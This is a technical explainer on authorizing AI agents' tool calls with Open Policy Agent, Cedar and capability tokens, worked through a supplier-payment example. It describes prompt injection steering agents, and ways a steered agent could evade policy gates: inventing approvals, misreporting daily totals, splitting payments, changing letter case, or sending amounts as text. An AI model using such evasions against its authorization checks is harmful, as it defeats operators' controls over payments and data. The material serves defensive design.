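# Policy as code for AI agents: authorization with Open Policy Agent and Cedar

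## Agents, tool calls and decisions made outside the model

Policy as code means keeping authorization rules, the rules on who may do what, in files that a separate program evaluates. Engineers can review and test these rules, and change them without changing the application they govern. Companies have used this method for about ten years to control servers, networks and user accounts, and now also use it to control AI agents.

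An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a payment service, an email account or a file system. The model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives its arguments. Conventional software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next step.

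Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, file systems and outside services. MCP defines how calls are sent, but as Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out, it has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs, so whoever runs the agent has to add one. This check is often placed in a gateway, a server that relays calls between the agent and its tools.

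Much of the need for such a check comes from prompt injection, in which text in a document, web page or tool result steers the model. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data. Amazon Web Services writes in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that to a model "everything is only tokens". An agent that reads a line about changed bank details in a supplier's invoice may act on it as if the company running the agent had written it. Agents can also make bad calls by mistake, without an attacker. A retailer's customer service agent could refund more than the limit, or look up one customer's data while serving another.

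### The path of one call

Phil Windley built a small working example of the check, described in *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw*. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for agents that use tools, and Cedar is a policy language with its own engine. Windley changed OpenClaw in one place, immediately before a tool runs. The policy enforcement point (PEP) there stops each call, requests a decision and enforces it. A separate service running Cedar, the policy decision point (PDP), makes the decision, and the agent contains no authorization logic.

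Windley's follow-up post, *Beyond Denial* (2026), follows an agent through this loop as it tries to create a file containing "Hello World!". The policy permits writing under the temporary directories /tmp and /var/tmp and forbids it under protected system paths such as /etc. The model proposes to write /etc/demo-test.txt. The enforcement point intercepts the call and sends a request to Cedar, which refuses it, so the file is never written. The agent receives the refusal as a structured result, like a tool's output, with the reason and sometimes a hint about what would be acceptable. It then plans again and proposes /tmp/demo-test.txt, which the enforcement point allows.

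A request to the decision point has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action is on) and the context (any other facts the rules need). Implementations fill these parts differently. In Windley's demonstration, the principal is the agent. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses the human user as the principal, the tool's name as the action and a fixed placeholder as the resource, and puts the call's arguments in the context, according to its documentation page *Cedar Authorization*. With that mapping, the rules cannot distinguish between two agents working for the same user unless the context identifies them. The AuthZEN Authorization API, final since January 2026, standardizes the request with the same four parts but calls the principal the "subject". Baran (2026) observes in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*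 that the standard does not specify where the enforcement point sits or how the decision point gets its facts.

Windley's second version lets the agent consult the policy before it acts. The planning step gives Cedar the principal and the action but leaves the resource unknown, and Cedar returns the conditions that remain to be met. In this case, the path must be under one of the two temporary directories. These conditions go into the model's instructions, and the agent writes to /tmp on its first attempt. The enforcement point still checks the concrete call, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following those instructions. Windley lists fewer refusals and better plans among the benefits, but supports this with a single file-writing scenario and gives no counts. Manning's *Cedar authorization with OpenClaw agents*, the appendix of a book that uses the same code, makes clear that the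 demonstrations are for teaching, not production.

### What separate rule files add

A developer could write the same checks into each tool. A payment function can compare an amount with a limit in one line, and the limit holds even if someone has manipulated the model. AWS acknowledges that such checks are more robust than instructions in a prompt, but says that when security logic is spread over many tools and services, it is hard to tell what a given agent can do.

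AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, the documentation of a TypeScript toolkit for agents, describes the benefits of moving rules out of the agent's code. Reviewers can read the rules as one document, and engineers can test them without starting the agent or calling a model. If a running server supplies the rules, their owner can change one without releasing the application again. The toolkit also has a shadow mode, which evaluates every call and logs the decision but blocks nothing. The documentation recommends starting in this mode because a first policy nearly always refuses calls its writer meant to permit.

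Rules moved outside the model can still be wrong. In the same toolkit, the check fails closed, meaning that it refuses a call if the policy engine fails. But it allows a call that matches no rule, unless the policy's writer has set refusal as the default. An organization could therefore review, test and version its policy and still leave a new tool unrestricted.

### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts the two open-source engines that recur in this work, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, and sorts its projects by maturity. CNCF (2026) describes graduated projects as stable, widely adopted and ready for production, incubating projects as used successfully in production by a small number of users, and sandbox projects as experimental and not yet widely tested in production.

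Open Policy Agent (OPA) began at the company Styra, which first released it in July 2016 according to CNCF's *OPA Sandbox Proposal*. Its founders thought that rules in wikis, PDFs and emails could no longer keep up with automated systems, according to Styra's *Open Policy Agent Moved to CNCF Incubating Status*. OPA is a general-purpose engine that evaluates structured data of any shape against rules in a language called Rego, and it can return more than a yes or no. It joined the CNCF sandbox in 2018 and moved to incubation a year later. By 2021, its maintainers came from Google, Microsoft, VMware and Styra, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation*. In August 2025, OPA's creators and many of their colleagues left Styra for Apple, a heavy user of the engine. They promised on the Open Policy Agent site that governance, licensing and the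 list of maintainers would not change, apart from the maintainers' employer, and releases have continued in 2026. Among agent products, AI SDK has a package that submits each tool call to OPA. In the draft *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, propose that an agent asking for access to an account should attach Rego rules limiting its own behavior.

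Cedar is younger and narrower than Open Policy Agent. According to The Stack's *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents*, it began as an AWS research project to supply the language and engine for Amazon Verified Permissions, which handles authorization for customers' applications. AWS released it as open source in May 2023. Its designers left out any feature that would prevent mathematical analysis of policies, so a tool can prove, for instance, that an edited policy permits nothing new. CNCF accepted it at the sandbox level on October 8, 2025, according to CNCF's *Cedar*. An AWS team still leads development. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* names Cloudflare, MongoDB and StrongDM among the adopters and maintainers, and argues that the language is ready for production regardless of its sandbox status. The sandbox label is odd given that Amazon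 sells a commercial product built on Cedar.

That product is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, or AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on March 3, 2026. It attaches to AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and remote tools, and refuses any call that no Cedar policy permits. When an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would refuse regardless of its arguments. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now also covers Dogwood, a second language that AWS released in August 2026 for rules that depend on what an agent did earlier in a session. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, software that confines agents to a sandbox. One reason, according to Raman (2026) in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, is that Cedar makes it possible to compare two policies with certainty.

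### The argument for deciding outside the model

The case for all this machinery rests on three premises:

1. Text that a model reads can steer what it writes.
2. The model affects the world only through its tools.
3. A gate at the tool boundary can decide on a call without trusting the model.

If they hold, a limit enforced at the gate applies to the agent no matter what the model has read. AWS makes nearly the same argument and concludes that builders should treat the model as an untrusted actor. AWS sells a gateway, but the reasoning applies to any gateway.

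The simplest alternative to a gate is to write the limits into the model's instructions, but steering makes this less reliable. Those instructions are also text, and injected text can counteract them. AWS guidance for agent builders calls authorization by prompt alone insufficient and rates the risk of relying on it as high. The possibility of steering does not by itself justify a gate for a harmless tool, because it does not establish how often steering happens.

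The claim about tools holds because a model's output has no effect until a program acts on it, and that program can check the output first. The check can miss things because a call may not describe everything the tool will do. For example, a tool that runs shell commands can push code to a repository even where a rule forbids the dedicated tool for pushing code. AI SDK recommends breaking such commands into parts, applying the same rule to those parts, and refusing any command that can't be handled this way. According to AI SDK, this doesn't help with a tool that, once approved, has side effects beyond its stated input, so it recommends running such tools in an isolated environment.

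The gate can avoid having to trust the model by using facts the model did not supply. One of AWS's sample policies permits bulk discounts only to platinum customers ordering at least 50 items, and never on limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity and the products in its tool call. The policy is weaker here because the gate can enforce limits on these arguments but cannot determine from them whether they are true.

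AWS compares the policy gate with two other ways of restraining an agent. A fixed workflow removes most of the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Requiring a person to approve every action removes the agent's autonomy and wears out the approver until approval means little. A policy can require human approval only for the calls that warrant it. The argument supports the claim that a policy limits the harm a manipulated or mistaken agent can do, but not that the agent will choose well among the actions the policy allows.

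### A purchasing agent

For example, a company might let an agent pay its suppliers within set limits. The agent may pay up to $1,000 at a time without approval, as long as its unapproved payments total no more than $5,000 a day. A payment that would exceed either limit needs a person's approval, given at most five minutes before the payment runs. No single payment may exceed $10,000, even with approval.

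Suppose the model proposes to pay a supplier $800. The request that reaches the decision point might look like this, with amounts in cents:

```json
{
  "principal": "purchasing-agent",
  "action": "pay_supplier",
  "resource": "supplier-114",
  "context": {
    "amount_cents": 80000,
    "unapproved_today_cents": 200000,
    "approval": null
  }
}
```

The model chose the supplier and the amount, but the enforcement point has to fetch the day's total from the company's payment records and any approval from wherever the company keeps them. If the model supplied this information, a steered model could get around the daily limit by reporting a total of zero, or around the approval rule by inventing an approval.

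| Payment | Unapproved total so far today | Approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $2,000 | none | allow |
| $800 | $4,500 | none | hold for a person |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | 3 minutes old | allow |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | 6 minutes old | hold for a new approval |
| $12,000 | $0 | 1 minute old | refuse |

The daily limit exists partly because agents plan around refusals, as Windley's did. An agent that cannot make a $3,000 payment may try three payments of $1,000, even if no one has steered it, and each would pass the single-payment rule. The limit caps such payments at $5,000 a day. That is also the most a fully steered agent could send to the wrong account in a day without a person's involvement, because none of the four rules restricts who receives the money.

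## How Rego and Cedar reach a decision

The purchasing agent's simplest rule lets it pay up to $1,000 at a time without approval. In both Rego and Cedar, this takes one comparison between the amount and the limit. It is harder to work out what each engine does when the amount is missing or arrives as text instead of a number. A limit that works on every normal payment can let such a payment through.

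### Rules and undefined values in Rego

Rego extends Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, to JSON documents like the sample request above. OPA evaluates a policy against two such documents. `input` is the request from the enforcement point, and `data` holds whatever the operator has stored with the engine, such as a list of approved suppliers. A rule gives a name a value if every condition in its body holds:

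```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "pay_supplier"
    input.resource in data.approved_suppliers
}
```

If both conditions hold, `allow` is true. If the supplier isn't on the list, or the request has no `resource` field, the body fails and the rule gives `allow` no value. Rego calls this undefined, which is different from false. Comparing an undefined value with anything also gives undefined, so every condition that compares a missing field fails without an error message. The `default` line makes `allow` false when no rule gives it a value. Styra's *Rego Keyword* explains that with this line the caller always gets true or false, even for a request in an unexpected format.

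Limits can also be kept in the stored data. In one of Styra's examples, the maximum amount is 1,000 unless `data` lists a higher maximum for the requester's role. The maximum for staff is 10,000, so a staff request for 3,000 passes. The owner of the limits can change them in `data` without editing a rule.

When several rules share a name, OPA treats them as alternatives, so `allow` is true if any `allow` rule succeeds. Adding another one can therefore widen access but not narrow it. A sample in Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, shows how easy this is to forget. Its last rule, under a comment about blocking file deletion unconditionally, allows any tool not named `file_delete`, so every user can now use all the other tools. Administrators can still delete files because an earlier rule allows them everything.

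Since version 1.0, OPA has required the keyword `if` before a rule's body. Samples from Microsoft and AI SDK still omit it, so OPA 1.x rejects them unless the operator turns on compatibility with the older syntax.

### When two Rego rules disagree

A rule's value can be any JSON value, so a policy can return an answer together with a reason:

```rego
decision := {"answer": "ask", "reason": "payment over $1,000"} if {
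    input.context.amount_cents > 100000
}

decision := {"answer": "ask", "reason": "daily total over $5,000"} if {
    input.context.amount_cents + input.context.unapproved_today_cents > 500000
}
```

A $1,200 payment on a day when the unapproved total already stands at $4,500 satisfies both rules. Both refer it to a person, but for different reasons, and OPA accepts only one value for `decision`, so it stops with an error and returns no decision. Open Policy Agent's *complete rules must not produce multiple outputs* warns that a policy with this fault can work for years before a request exposes it. The page recommends making the conditions mutually exclusive, even where a conflict seems impossible. Policy writers can also join the rules with `else`, so that OPA takes the first one that succeeds.

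Other faults produce no error. The function `startswith` expects two pieces of text, and the compiler rejects a rule that passes it the number 1. But the compiler can't check a value from `input`, which isn't available until evaluation. According to Open Policy Agent's *OPA Errors Guide*, a wrong type during evaluation makes the result undefined, and evaluation continues. So a rule meant to block account numbers with a certain prefix would fail to block one sent as a number. The `--strict-builtin-errors` flag of the `opa eval` command stops evaluation and reports the error.

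### Built-in functions for checking evidence

Rego policies can call built-in functions to compute hashes (`crypto.sha256`), read the clock (`time.now_ns`) and query other services (`http.send`). Other built-in functions verify JSON Web Tokens, which are signed objects that carry claims about a user or a request.

The recommended function for tokens is `io.jwt.decode_verify`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Token Verification Built-ins*, the function takes a token and a set of constraints, which must include a key or certificate and can name the expected issuer and audience. It checks the signature, compares the token's validity period with the current time, and returns the claims only if every check passes. If the policy names no issuer, the function accepts a token from any issuer whose signature matches the key. `io.jwt.decode` reads the claims without checking the signature, and the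 documentation warns against relying on it alone.

These functions are not available everywhere that Rego runs. AI SDK can run a policy inside the application after the developer compiles it to WebAssembly, a portable program format. According to the documentation, support for the token functions there depends on the surrounding software kit, so a policy that verifies approvals on an OPA server may not work inside the application. If a policy looks up someone's permissions in an identity service, the decision also depends on whether that service is running and how fast it responds.

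### Permit and forbid policies in Cedar

Cedar has a fixed structure where Rego leaves the design to the writer. Every policy either permits or forbids. Its scope says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions:

```cedar
permit (
    principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
    action == Action::"pay_supplier",
    resource in SupplierGroup::"approved"
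);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"pay_supplier",
    resource
)
when { resource.suspended };
```

The first policy lets the agent pay any supplier in the approved group. The second stops anyone from paying a suspended supplier. The application provides the data that both policies use, including which suppliers are in the group and which are suspended.

For each request, Cedar evaluates every relevant policy to true, false or error. Cedar's documentation gives the steps that follow:

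1. If any forbid policy is true, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, the answer is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

The order of the policies does not affect the decision. A reader can also understand a forbid policy on its own, because no permit policy, present or future, can override it.

A policy that ends in an error has no effect on any of the three steps. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request on which some policy fails, but worried that an application running well with 100 policies might suddenly refuse everything because of a faulty 101st. Cedar returns the errors along with its decision, so an application can still choose to refuse the request. As of version 4.11.0, skipping the faulty policy is still the only error handling in Cedar's source code. The designers' worry makes sense for a photo-sharing service, but a company whose agent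 makes payments may well prefer an outage to a prohibition that silently stops working.

Many errors are avoidable with a schema, a typed description of the requests and entities that an application uses. A schema for supplier payments might read:

```cedar
entity Agent;
entity SupplierGroup;
entity Supplier in [SupplierGroup] { suspended: Bool };

action pay_supplier appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent],
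    resource: [Supplier],
    context: { amount_cents: Long }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's whole-number type. Before a policy goes into use, Cedar's validator can check it against the schema and report a misspelled field, a number compared with text, or an optional field that the policy reads without first confirming that it exists. Validation is optional. AgentCore generates its schema from the tools' input descriptions, and AWS's *Limitations* lists a 400 KB cap on the combined schema for all tools.

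### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar has no loops, floating-point numbers or regular expressions. Its only operator for text patterns is `like`, in which an asterisk matches any run of characters. It has no functions for changing letter case or for splitting or reformatting text.

Some of these omissions keep decisions fast. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says that evaluation time normally grows in proportion to the size of the policies, and at worst with the square of that size. In *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization* (2024), Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues describe Rego as more expressive but say its evaluation can take exponential time in the worst case, though typical authorization rules stay well short of that. Cedar leaves out the text-changing operators partly so that policies can be analyzed mathematically.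 Another reason, given in Cedar's *Security requirement*, is that the people writing policies may be customers of the service, who should not have to work out its formatting rules.

The application therefore has to put its data into a consistent form before asking for a decision. Cedar's example is a service that accepts the same object identifier with or without dashes and in upper or lower case. A forbid policy that names one spelling doesn't match the others, so a caller can get around it by changing a letter's case. This matters more with an agent because the model writes the arguments of each call. If a payment system treats `SUPPLIER-114` and `supplier-114` as the same account, a steered model can get around a policy that forbids one spelling by trying the other.

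Cedar also cannot check evidence. Its operators and functions cover comparison, text matching, logic, whole-number arithmetic, membership in sets and groups, and IP addresses, and its data types add dates and durations. None of these can compute a hash, verify a signature, read the clock or contact another service. The enforcement point must do that work and pass the result to Cedar as context. For an approval, it would verify the signature, calculate the approval's age, and add fields such as `approval_verified: true` and `approval_age_seconds: 180`. The policy would then check whether the approval is recent enough.

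Rego users can divide the work in the same way, which keeps the policy short and lets them test it without keys or sample tokens. But `approval_verified` is then only as reliable as the code that sets it, so anyone reviewing the policy has to review that code too. Verifying the approval in Rego puts the issuer, audience and time checks in the policy file.

Under either arrangement, the enforcement point should not copy the model's arguments into the same record as the verified facts, because the model could then supply its own argument called `approval_verified`. AgentCore keeps the two separate. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a policy reads the tool's parameters from the context and the claims in the user's access token from tags.

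### One limit, written two ways

The $1,000 limit can be a permission, which allows payments up to the limit, or a prohibition, which allows payments in general and blocks those above it. The examples below leave out approvals, so they refuse anything over $1,000. This is the permission in Rego:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "pay_supplier"
    input.context.amount_cents <= 100000
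}
```

And this is the prohibition, in a separate policy:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "pay_supplier"
    not over_limit
}

over_limit if input.context.amount_cents > 100000
```

In Cedar, the permission is a single policy:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.amount_cents <= 100000 };
```

The prohibition needs a general permit and a forbid:

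```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.amount_cents > 100000 };
```

All four versions allow $800 and refuse $1,200. They differ on faulty input:

| `amount_cents` | Rego permission | Rego prohibition | Cedar permission | Cedar prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `80000` | allow | allow | allow | allow |
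| missing | refuse | **allow** | refuse | **allow** |
| `"80000"` (text) | refuse | refuse | refuse | **allow** |

When the amount is missing, the comparison in the Rego permission is undefined, so the rule's body fails and the default refuses the payment. The comparison in the Rego prohibition is also undefined, so `over_limit` has no value, `not over_limit` succeeds and the payment goes through. In Cedar, reading a missing field is an error, and Cedar ignores a policy that produces one. For the permission, Cedar ignores the only permit policy and refuses the payment. For the prohibition, it ignores the forbid policy, and the general permit allows the payment.

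Text also causes an error in Cedar, because `<=` and `>` accept only whole numbers. The outcome is therefore the same as for a missing amount, whatever the size of the payment. The prohibition would not block $50,000 sent as `"5000000"`, just as it would not block $800.

Rego refuses the text amount in both versions, but only because of how it sorts values. When types differ, it ranks null lowest, followed by true and false, then numbers, then text. Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, a separate Rego interpreter, sets out this order in its source code. Any text, including `"50"`, therefore counts as more than 100,000. An amount of null counts as less than any number, so both Rego versions allow it. OPA's compiler gives no warning. Styra's *rego_type_error* explains that the compiler can reject a comparison between a literal number and literal text, but checks values from `input` only if it has a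 schema for them.

Cedar has no null value, so the sample request in the previous section, which has `"approval": null` when there is no approval, would have to leave that field out.

A safer Rego prohibition first defines what an acceptable amount is, then refuses everything else:

```rego
over_limit if not within_limit

within_limit if {
    is_number(input.context.amount_cents)
    input.context.amount_cents <= 100000
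}
```

If the amount is missing, null or text, `within_limit` has no value and the policy refuses the payment. One Cloud Please, a blog on cloud computing, suggests a similar change for Cedar, which for this limit would be:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless { context has amount_cents && context.amount_cents <= 100000 };
```

This blocks a payment with no amount, because `has` returns false and Cedar never reaches the comparison. An amount sent as text still gets through, because the field exists, so Cedar tries the comparison, gets an error and ignores the policy. The schema requires the amount to be a whole number, but according to Cedar's documentation on validation, the authorizer doesn't check policies or requests against the schema when it makes a decision. The application has to turn on request validation, or have Cedar use the schema when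 it reads the JSON, and then refuse any request that fails. It can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error, which One Cloud Please recommends considering. That covers errors the validator can't rule out, such as a missing entity or a sum too large for Cedar's number type.

The permit policy failed safely when the amount was missing or was text, but its condition does not restrict any other permit policy. If a colleague later adds a policy that permits the finance team's agents to make all payments, the $1,000 limit no longer binds them. A forbid policy would still apply, so it is better for a limit that must hold whatever other policies people add, as long as the enforcement point validates requests and refuses any that cause errors.

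### Answers other than yes and no

The purchasing agent's rules have a third outcome, which is to hold a payment until a person approves it. A Rego policy can return this outcome directly. In AI SDK's package, the policy returns `allow`, `deny` or `requires-approval`, with an optional reason. The reason goes to the model after a refusal, or to the person asked to approve.

Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so the application has to work out which refusals a person may override. Cedar's diagnostics help by listing the policies that determined the decision. After a refusal, the list contains the forbid policies that applied, or is empty if the request was refused only because no policy permitted it. The application can use this to tell a prohibited payment from one that no policy covers.

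The engines also differ when no rule matches. Cedar denies the request, while OPA returns an undefined result unless the policy has a default. The program that called OPA then has to handle that result, and under AI SDK's package an unmatched call can run. For tools that an agent discovers while running, such as those on an MCP server, the package has a wrapper that sends unmatched calls to a person by default, because rules for those tools couldn't have been written in advance. Another helper, meant for local development and automated testing, allows every call if no policy has been configured. In production, a missing file path would therefore turn off the check.

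### One toolkit for both engines

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit accepts Rego and Cedar policies alongside its own rules in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, so a company can keep the policies it already has. The toolkit checks the YAML rules first, and the first rule that matches determines the decision. If none match, it queries the policy engines in the order the developer registered them and stops at the first one that returns a decision.

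This order removes one of Cedar's main guarantees, that a forbid always overrides a permit, because an allow from OPA ends the process before Cedar runs. One of the tutorial's samples, which it calls "defense in depth", has a Rego policy that lets administrators do anything and a Cedar policy that forbids writing to restricted resources. Under the order the tutorial describes, an administrator's agent could still write to those resources.

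Rego prohibitions can also have no effect. By default, the toolkit queries OPA only for the value of `allow`. The tutorial has a `deny` rule against requests of more than 8,192 tokens from agents that are not administrators, but Rego gives the name `deny` no special meaning and no `allow` rule refers to it, so a web search with 10,000 tokens would pass. Cedar prohibitions can similarly fail because of action names. The toolkit converts `pay_supplier` to `PaySupplier`, so a forbid policy that uses the original name never applies.

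If the toolkit finds no OPA program on the machine, its local mode switches to a simple built-in evaluator. Microsoft's list of patterns for this evaluator includes equality and negation but not comparisons such as `<=`, which the $1,000 limit needs. Microsoft recommends the evaluator for development and testing.

### Speed

The best-known speed comparison comes from Cedar's own designers. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, compared Cedar 3.0.1 with Rego 0.61.0 and with OpenFGA, an engine for permissions based on relationships. The test applications were a model of Google Drive's file sharing, a model of GitHub's repository permissions, and a small to-do list program. For each dataset size, they generated 200 random datasets and ran 500 requests against each, with everything already in memory. The timings exclude loading, parsing and network traffic.

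Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median times were 60.4 times faster than Rego's on file sharing, 80.8 times faster on repositories and 42.8 times faster on to-do lists. The gap widened as the data grew. With 5 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median file-sharing request took Cedar 4 microseconds and Rego 76 microseconds. With 50 of each, it took Cedar 5 microseconds and Rego 676.

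All three applications depend on nested membership, such as a user who belongs to a group that can view a folder containing a document. Cedar has an operator for this, while the Rego policies had to search the whole network of groups on each request. The paper says that working out the memberships beforehand improves Rego's scaling "a great deal", but this moves part of the logic out of the policy. Checking a payment limit involves no such search, so these ratios are weak evidence of how the engines compare on that task. Both engines have also had major new versions since the paper.

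A newer comparison, Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, covers Rego, Cedar and OpenFGA. It isn't independent either, because Teleport sells access-control software and included its own engine in the test. According to the projects' own guidance, both engines can reach a decision in about a millisecond. AWS says developers using Cedar typically report less than that, even with hundreds of policies. For decisions that must be made within about 1 millisecond, Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* describes a restricted part of Rego in which adding rules barely increases evaluation time.

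Differences this small hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for a model's next step. How an application calls the engine can matter more. Microsoft estimates that starting OPA's command-line program for each decision adds 50 to 200 milliseconds, at least 70 times as long as Rego's slowest median in the file-sharing test.

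## Capability declarations and capability tokens

People who build agents use the word "capability" for declarations, grants and tokens. A company's purchasing agent might advertise to other programs that it can pay suppliers. That advertisement is a declaration, and it gives the agent no authority, however detailed it is. A grant is a rule in the company's policy, which could permit the agent to pay up to $1,000 at a time. A token is a signed object that a server might give the agent just before a payment, valid for one transfer within the next 30 seconds.

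Capability declarations help programs find each other. An MCP server describes its tools and their arguments. An agent that uses Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, publishes an "agent card" of what it offers. The card's author can list anything, including permission for the purchasing agent to pay $50,000. Neither Cedar nor OPA reads agent cards, so that entry has no effect by itself. It becomes dangerous if a setup script copies the card into the stored data that a Rego policy uses, because the card's author has then set the agent's limit. Similarly, a rule that allows every tool described as read-only depends on the honesty of whoever wrote the description.

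*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency on a person's behalf, separates capability declarations from authority. It generates agent cards for discovery, but an agent's authority comes from an identity certificate that its owner signs. The certificate identifies the agent and the owner by their public keys and lists the granted capabilities, such as payment or negotiation. It also gives the largest amount of each asset that the agent may spend on its own, the permitted blockchains, an expiry date and a hash of the agent's policy. The component that holds the signing keys accepts a policy only if its hash matches the one in the certificate, so an attacker can't get an edited policy accepted without the owner's signature.

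### The confused deputy

Capability tokens descend from a fix for an older problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out someone else's instructions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

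Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and could not indicate which one it was using. His solution replaces file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorize writing to it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for it. Programmers now call this design object capabilities.

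An agent that pays invoices is in the same position as the compiler, because it uses the company's credentials to pay an account number that comes from the supplier's document. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of three toolkits for this weakness: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limit which tools an agent can reach, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized.

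To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system. This shows how the software handles a bad call, not how often models produce one. A developer can add the missing check to any of the three. Mellafe Zuvic also insists that no part of the policy behind that check may come from a model's output, even when someone writes the policy in advance, because the text that corrupts the call could then corrupt the policy too.

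### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Hardy's capabilities worked inside one operating system. To use them between computers, a service needs an object that it can recognize as its own and that the holder can't alter to gain authority. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built one from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. In one of their examples, a storage service grants access to numbered chunks of data, and later holders add restrictions, called caveats:

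```text
s1 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
s2 = HMAC(s1, "chunk in 100 to 500")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "operation is read")
```

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code. Someone holding `s2` can add the read-only caveat and compute `s3` without contacting the service. Whoever receives `s3` can't compute `s2` from it, so they can't remove the caveat. The service repeats the calculation from its root key and checks every caveat against the request. A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a user has logged in there.

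Passing on authority this way, with restrictions added but never removed, is called attenuation. Checking a macaroon requires the same secret key as making one, so any verifier that holds the key can also create macaroons. Because of this weakness, only the original service can check them safely.

Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures, so a verifier needs no secret. According to the Biscuit library's documentation, a holder can again restrict a token offline, by adding a block to it, and removing or changing a block breaks the signature. The blocks contain rules in a logic language, so a verifier needs an engine to evaluate them. The Eclipse Foundation lists implementations in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript.

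### AGENTCAP's grant and token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, bring grants and tokens together for agents that use MCP. Their policy engine decides whether to issue a token for a proposed call, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. A grant in their policy language corresponds roughly to a permit policy in Cedar. The one for sending money in their banking example reads as follows:

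| Line of the grant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `grant send_money` | The name of the capability |
| `action: write` | The kind of operation |
| `resource: "bank_account/transfers"` | What the operation acts on |
| `intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]` | The purposes the agent may declare |
| `trust: >= 0.8` | The lowest trust score at which the agent can get a token |
| `requires: [get_balance]` | Another capability for which the agent must already hold a token |
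| `ttl: 30s` | How long the token lasts |
| `budget: 1` | The number of calls it covers |
| `deny_groups: [financial_write]` | A group that other rules can bar from combination with certain groups |
| `bound_params: [recipient]` | An argument that must not come only from untrusted text |

The budget limits only the number of calls. The grant language has no field for limiting amounts, so this grant would allow a transfer of $80 or $80,000. The purchasing agent's $1,000 limit would need a rule elsewhere.

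When the agent proposes a call, the policy engine tests seven conditions in this order:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where AGENTCAP puts agents whose trust score has fallen too low.
2. The tool corresponds to a capability in the policy's catalog.
3. Protected arguments, here the recipient, have an acceptable origin.
4. The declared purpose is on the grant's list.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
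6. The agent holds a valid token, from the same session, for every required capability.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

If any condition fails, the engine issues no token, records the reason and lowers the agent's trust score. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies its score by 0.7. A single refusal therefore leaves a new agent at 0.56, too low for `send_money`. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes in a row to qualify again. An agent that learns the rules from refusals, as Windley's did with its file path, would soon lose access to `send_money`.

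If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a JSON Web Token with thirteen fields. Six identify the token, agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. Three give the issue time, expiry time and number of calls. The other four hold the trust score at issue, the required capabilities, the exclusion groups and a reference to the audit record of the decision.

The agent presents this token with its call. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time, revocation status and remaining number of calls. It also checks that the token names the agent presenting it, and that the requested action and resource match those in the token. The gateway forwards the call to the MCP server only if every check passes.

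### Passing a token to another agent

A supervising agent may hand part of its work to others. In AGENTCAP, it can give a worker agent in the same session a token derived from its own if the policy allows delegation between those types of agent. The supervisor signs the new token, which must satisfy five conditions:

- The action is the same.
- The resource is the same.
- The budget is no greater.
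- The expiry time is no later.
- The remaining delegation depth, which limits how many more times holders can pass the authority on, is strictly smaller.

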